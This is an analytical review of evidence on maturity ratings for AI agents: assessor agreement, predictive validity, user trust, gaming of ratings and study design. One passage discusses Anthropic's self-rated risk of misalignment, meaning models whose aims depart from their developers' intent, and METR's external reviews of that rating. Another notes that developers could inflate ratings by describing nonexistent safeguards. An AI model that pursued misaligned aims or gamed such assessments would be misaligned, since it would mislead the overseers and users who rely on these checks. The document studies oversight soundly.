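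Earlier research on language models as judges of software gives mixed results. Naik and colleagues cite a study of ten labelling tasks in which models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other on some tasks, but much less well on others. In another study they cite, models' judgements of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with the results of running it. It is hard to guess which result applies to a maturity model, because rating an agent involves both simple searches, such as checking whether it has a step limit, and broader judgements, such as whether that limit is adequate.

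Naik and colleagues found no figures for how well assessors agree on levels in any of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents they examined. The closest example they give is OpenSSF Scorecard, which automatically checks the security of open-source projects. Its researchers had people review a sample by hand and reported how well the reviewers agreed. CLEAR, a composite score for agents, correlated strongly (0.83) with the opinions of 15 people in charge of deploying agents at companies, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. A buyer can infer from this that the score tends to follow expert opinion, but not how much the 15 experts differed.

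Two other cases give less direct evidence that ratings depend on the assessor. In the Portuguese pilot, colleagues at one company disagreed about the same practices because the director of legal affairs counted only what was in writing. At Sandia, PCMM assessments differed in approach and rigour even after two revisions of the scale. Neither case shows how much of the difference came from unclear criteria and how much from assessors using different evidence, so it remains unclear what to fix.

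An organisation could run a fairly cheap test of whether its assessors disagree because they gather different evidence or because they interpret the criteria differently. Two assessors would separately rate the same 20 systems from identical files, then rate another 20 after each had gathered their own evidence. If they agreed on 18 of the first 20 and 11 of the second, the organisation should standardise what assessors collect. If they agreed on 11 both times, it should start by clarifying the criteria. Naik and colleagues propose a similar but larger study, with at least two human experts for each agent, models from at least two companies, and rules fixed before the ratings begin.

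### When outsiders can't see the evidence

Some of the most important evidence about AI systems is confidential, so even perfect criteria won't make assessors agree. One example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, including misalignment, where a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

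Anthropic gave itself that rating, which is on an ordered scale. It also included its model Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review might catch a weak argument, but it isn't independent when the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section behind that rating in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted the published version, so an outsider who applied the same standards just as carefully could have reached a different verdict.

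Their review was fairly light because it relied on the internal report alone. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. The section it reviewed is about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

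The public and private texts of this section also gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public text acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but placed it below a factor of two. The private text gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a figure that close to two meant the pace had doubled, and readers of the public version would not have known how close it was.

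The text under review can change too. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of Anthropic's February report, its original review and an update that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. A review is therefore useful only if it identifies the version its reviewers read.

Readers also have to judge the reviewers. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or veto publication. METR reported that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same, apart from small changes of wording and method. The November terms were better for readers because, although Anthropic could still redact confidential information, METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

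Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, and also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

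METR's later finding that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the warning threshold is evidence against the suspicion that METR would approve whatever Anthropic wrote. The concern about authority remains, because a company that disliked a review could refuse access for the next one. With AgentStripes, a sceptical reader can download the same public code and repeat the assessment, but outsiders can't do this with Anthropic's internal report. METR's ties to the company and its terms of access therefore deserve as much attention as its verdict.

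## Whether higher ratings go with better outcomes

Agreement among assessors doesn't show that highly rated systems fail less often, so levels they all agree on could still be useless. A rating's predictive validity is how well it forecasts outcomes such as failures. A rating meant to calibrate trust also has to lead users to rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. There is very little evidence on whether higher-rated systems fail less often. There is more on how ratings affect users, but most of it concerns labels and scores much simpler than a maturity profile.

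### Ratings and failures

Nobody appears to have followed rated AI systems or companies over time to see whether those with higher ratings failed less often. Naik and colleagues found that repeated AgentStripes assessments mostly agreed when the evidence stayed the same, but they did not compare the levels with outcomes. They accept that, without such a study, there is no basis for claiming that an agent with more stripes will fail less.

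CLEAR has the most impressive figure of any scale, a correlation of 0.83 with deployment leads' ratings of readiness for deployment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehta (2025) ran six agents on 300 business tasks and combined five measures into one score: cost, speed, the share of tasks completed, compliance with safety and company policy, and how often an agent succeeded eight times in a row. Fifteen deployment leads then each reviewed results on 40 tasks and rated readiness on a five-point scale. Task completion alone had a correlation of 0.41 with their ratings. Squaring the correlations shows that CLEAR accounts for about 69% of the variation in the ratings, and task completion for about 17%.

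The study did not track how any agent performed in production, although Mehta describes the result as predicting "production success". It shows that experts care about more than accuracy. The most accurate agent completed 74.1% of the tasks at $5.12 each, while another completed 70.3% at 27 cents each. The experts valued reliability most, followed by policy compliance and cost. CLEAR includes all three, so its scores would probably have matched the experts' opinions whether or not those opinions were sound.

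Suppose the experts rate agent A above agent B, and A also has the higher CLEAR score. Over the next year, A makes 12 serious errors in every 10,000 jobs and B makes 5, because the company now using A connects it to a payment system that nobody tested. The CLEAR scores would match the experts' ranking exactly, but the agent with the higher score would have made serious errors more often.

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) reports only simulated outcomes. The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels and covers 12 areas of governance. In 750 simulation runs across five business scenarios, organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1. The differences between levels were statistically significant, but this means less than it would in a study of real companies, because a researcher can run a simulation as many times as needed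 to reach significance.

The 96.4% also depends on what the simulation assumes about governance. If its rules let an approval step stop nine out of ten harmful actions, simulated organisations with that step will have fewer incidents, even if real managers approve actions without checking them carefully. Acharya's result is a prediction that researchers could test on real companies.

The closest study of real incidents is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). They used software to search reports of 480 cases from the public AI Incident Database for signs that organisations had followed the EU's AI Act, the NIST AI RMF and the EU's data protection law. In 77.1% of the cases, they found no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires.

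The finding that 77% of cases showed no sign of monitoring does not show that monitoring prevents incidents, because every case in the sample is an incident. If 77% of companies without incidents also showed no sign of monitoring, monitoring would make no difference to the risk. The study also covers incidents from 2020 onwards, while the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024. None of the organisations had a maturity rating.

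Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. They caution that the first group is small and may come from better-run organisations. A bigger problem is that they judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light, which favoured the first group.

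Their results for the NIST framework show another problem. Nearly half of the incidents showed high alignment with it, largely because the organisation had withdrawn or suspended the system, usually after the harm. A company could therefore get credit for good governance by responding to its own system's failure. Scores that count responses to past failures should be kept separate from scores meant to predict future ones.

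Studies of the older Capability Maturity Model for software could not show whether higher ratings go with better outcomes for AI either, even if they found that organisations at level 3 deliver fewer defects than those at level 1. Ordinary software mostly stays the same until somebody changes it, but an AI system can get worse because its data change, and a process that prevents coding errors might not catch this.

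### Ratings and users' trust

A rating can raise users' trust without helping them judge which answers to trust. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Without a label, users accept 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With a label, they accept 78 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They reject 8 fewer right answers but accept 8 more wrong ones, so they still make 20 mistakes in total. If accepting a wrong answer can do serious harm, the label has made things worse.

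Experiments reported in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) show why this could happen. Users who trusted an AI assistant more were more likely to accept its wrong advice, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 depending on the task. They were also less likely to reject its good advice, with correlations of −0.74 to −0.90. Measuring only how much people trust a labelled system therefore doesn't show whether the label helped them.

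Many studies measure whether labels change people's trust, and their results conflict. A preregistered online experiment in *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals of approval generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites another study in which labels raised trust. It also cites a theory that labels matter most for moderately trustworthy systems and less for very good or very bad ones.

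In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank, and measured both their trust and how much they invested. Three groups had an automated advisor, which either had no seal, was certified by an agency as unbiased, or came with a mathematical proof that it would take their preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human advisor. The kind of assurance had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified advisor (€65,000 against €50,000), but this difference is only descriptive.

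The researchers then told participants that the investment had succeeded or failed, which changed their trust substantially. It is worrying that participants reacted to this result but mostly ignored the proof. A proof is strong evidence about the property it covers, whereas the result of a single investment is weak evidence about an advisor, since a good advisor can lose money in a bad month. However, participants were imagining the money, and people with real savings at stake might have read the seal more carefully.

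Quality scores seem to work better than seals, at least for choosing between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which participants were given three kinds of task over ten rounds. In each round they could do the task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One group learned nothing about the systems' quality, another saw each system's accuracy score, and a third also saw a score for the quality of the system's data.

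Without scores, participants used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. With accuracy scores, they avoided poor systems much more often, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But they delegated about the same share of decisions to AI as they did without scores, and the benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market.

The group with both scores also avoided the poor systems, but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned around 20% less than they could have by always delegating. The scores helped people choose a system, but many still relied on it too little. Erlei and colleagues suggest that one reason may be caution about risk, which more information would not necessarily change.

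Inaccurate numbers can also mislead users. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares people who saw well-calibrated confidence figures with those who saw figures that were too high or too low. In the first experiment, trust in the AI did not differ significantly among the three groups. In the second, people trusted the overconfident AI less than the well-calibrated one. Users therefore sometimes respond to poor calibration, but designers can't rely on them to do so.

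Steinmetz and colleagues report no such experiment for the TCMM. They write that they have found it "tremendously useful" in conversations between developers and users, which is encouraging, but they also designed it. Under their criteria, a system can't reach level 4 for performance characterization until somebody has measured how well users do their job with it, and nobody appears to have measured this for the TCMM itself.

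Participants in the experiments made limited use of two simple scores, so some users will probably misread a TCMM profile unless an expert explains that a high level for performance characterization doesn't mean high accuracy.

### Ethics washing and Goodhart's law

Ethics washing is a show of ethical practice that makes a company look more responsible than it is. Dotan and colleagues warn that poorly implemented risk management can become "a misleading veneer of trustworthy processes". In survey figures they cite, the share of companies working to reduce unfairness and bias rose only from 13% in 2019 to 17% in 2022, although researchers and companies published many tools for doing so during that period.

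Maturity levels could be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Suppose that companies with a written plan for AI incidents have fewer incidents because companies that write plans are also careful in other ways. A large customer then requires a plan from every supplier. Careless suppliers copy a template and their maturity level rises, but they have as many incidents as before. A scale could therefore pass a validation study and lose its predictive validity once contracts depend on it.

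Ratings have had mixed effects in other fields. According to the research that Erlei and colleagues review, displaying restaurant hygiene grades improved practices and moved customers towards cleaner restaurants. Public report cards in healthcare also changed providers' behaviour, but some providers responded by selecting their patients, since a hospital can improve its record by treating fewer seriously ill people. An AI company could similarly submit only its easiest uses for assessment.

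Requiring evidence is a convincing reply to this objection only if the scale requires results as well as policies. Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to record proof for every score, which makes an empty claim harder to sustain, but the proof may itself be a document. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise an agent's ratings by describing safeguards that don't exist. For higher levels they require actual runs, which are much harder to fake, particularly if the developer has not seen the tests.

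Outside checking helps for a similar reason, since an auditor can ask to see the incident plan in use. It won't help much if the scale rewards the wrong thing, because even an honest auditor will then be verifying irrelevant paperwork. The seal experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues also suggests that outside approval influences users mainly when they already trust whoever gives it.

Dotan and colleagues also prefer voluntary use. They chose the NIST framework partly because a company that isn't trying to satisfy a regulator can treat maturity as something to keep working on. This is a good argument for private self-assessment, where inflated scores mostly mislead the company itself. But they also want to help investors and consumers evaluate companies, and the argument is weaker when outsiders use the results. Sellers who can choose whether to publish their ratings tend to publish only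 the good ones, so voluntary ratings would make the market look better to buyers than it is.

### Designing a validation study

Naik and colleagues propose a larger study to test whether assessors agree on AgentStripes levels and whether those levels predict outcomes. They would select agents from a defined population using criteria unrelated to the agents' ratings. Testers who don't know the levels would break the agents' tools and network connections, attack the agents in authorised tests, and record how often they fail or recover. The researchers would publish their hypotheses in advance, including the smallest effect they consider important.

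The study should also compare the levels with a simpler measure, such as accuracy. If an agent's accuracy predicts failures just as well, a buyer has little reason to pay for 40 ratings. The researchers need to allow for the work each agent does, because companies may give their best-rated agents the hardest jobs, which would make those agents look worse than they are.

Deliberately causing faults is practical because serious incidents are rare. Suppose that 5% of companies with low ratings and 2.5% of those with high ratings have a serious incident in a year. Researchers would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The study has to compare many agents at different levels, so testing one agent thousands of times isn't enough.

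Real incidents are still worth counting, because a test can include only faults that somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organisations define, monitor and report incidents inconsistently, which makes cases hard to compare. A mature company may appear to have more incidents than an immature one because it looks for and logs them. A fair study would have to apply the same definition and monitoring to every organisation.

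A separate experiment should test how TCMM ratings affect users. Researchers could randomly show nuclear analysts no rating, the TCMM profile alone, or the profile with an accuracy figure. Each analyst would use two chatbots with the same level for performance characterization, one right 79% of the time and the other 35%. If analysts who saw only the profile relied on both chatbots equally, the level would have failed to help them, or even misled them. The researchers should count both the wrong answers that analysts accept and the right ones they reject. They should continue for several weeks because trust keeps changing as people use a system, as Liebherr and colleagues point out.

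A company that wants an AI agent for one job can run a smaller test of its own without waiting for evidence that higher ratings go with better outcomes. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method in which the company sets a reliability target, measures the agent under several forms of human oversight, and picks the cheapest form that meets the target. The company then tests that choice on new cases, because the form it picked may have met the target by luck on the old ones. If the target is 95% and the agent and its supervisors handle 59 new cases without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that they meet the target, provided that future cases resemble those in the test.
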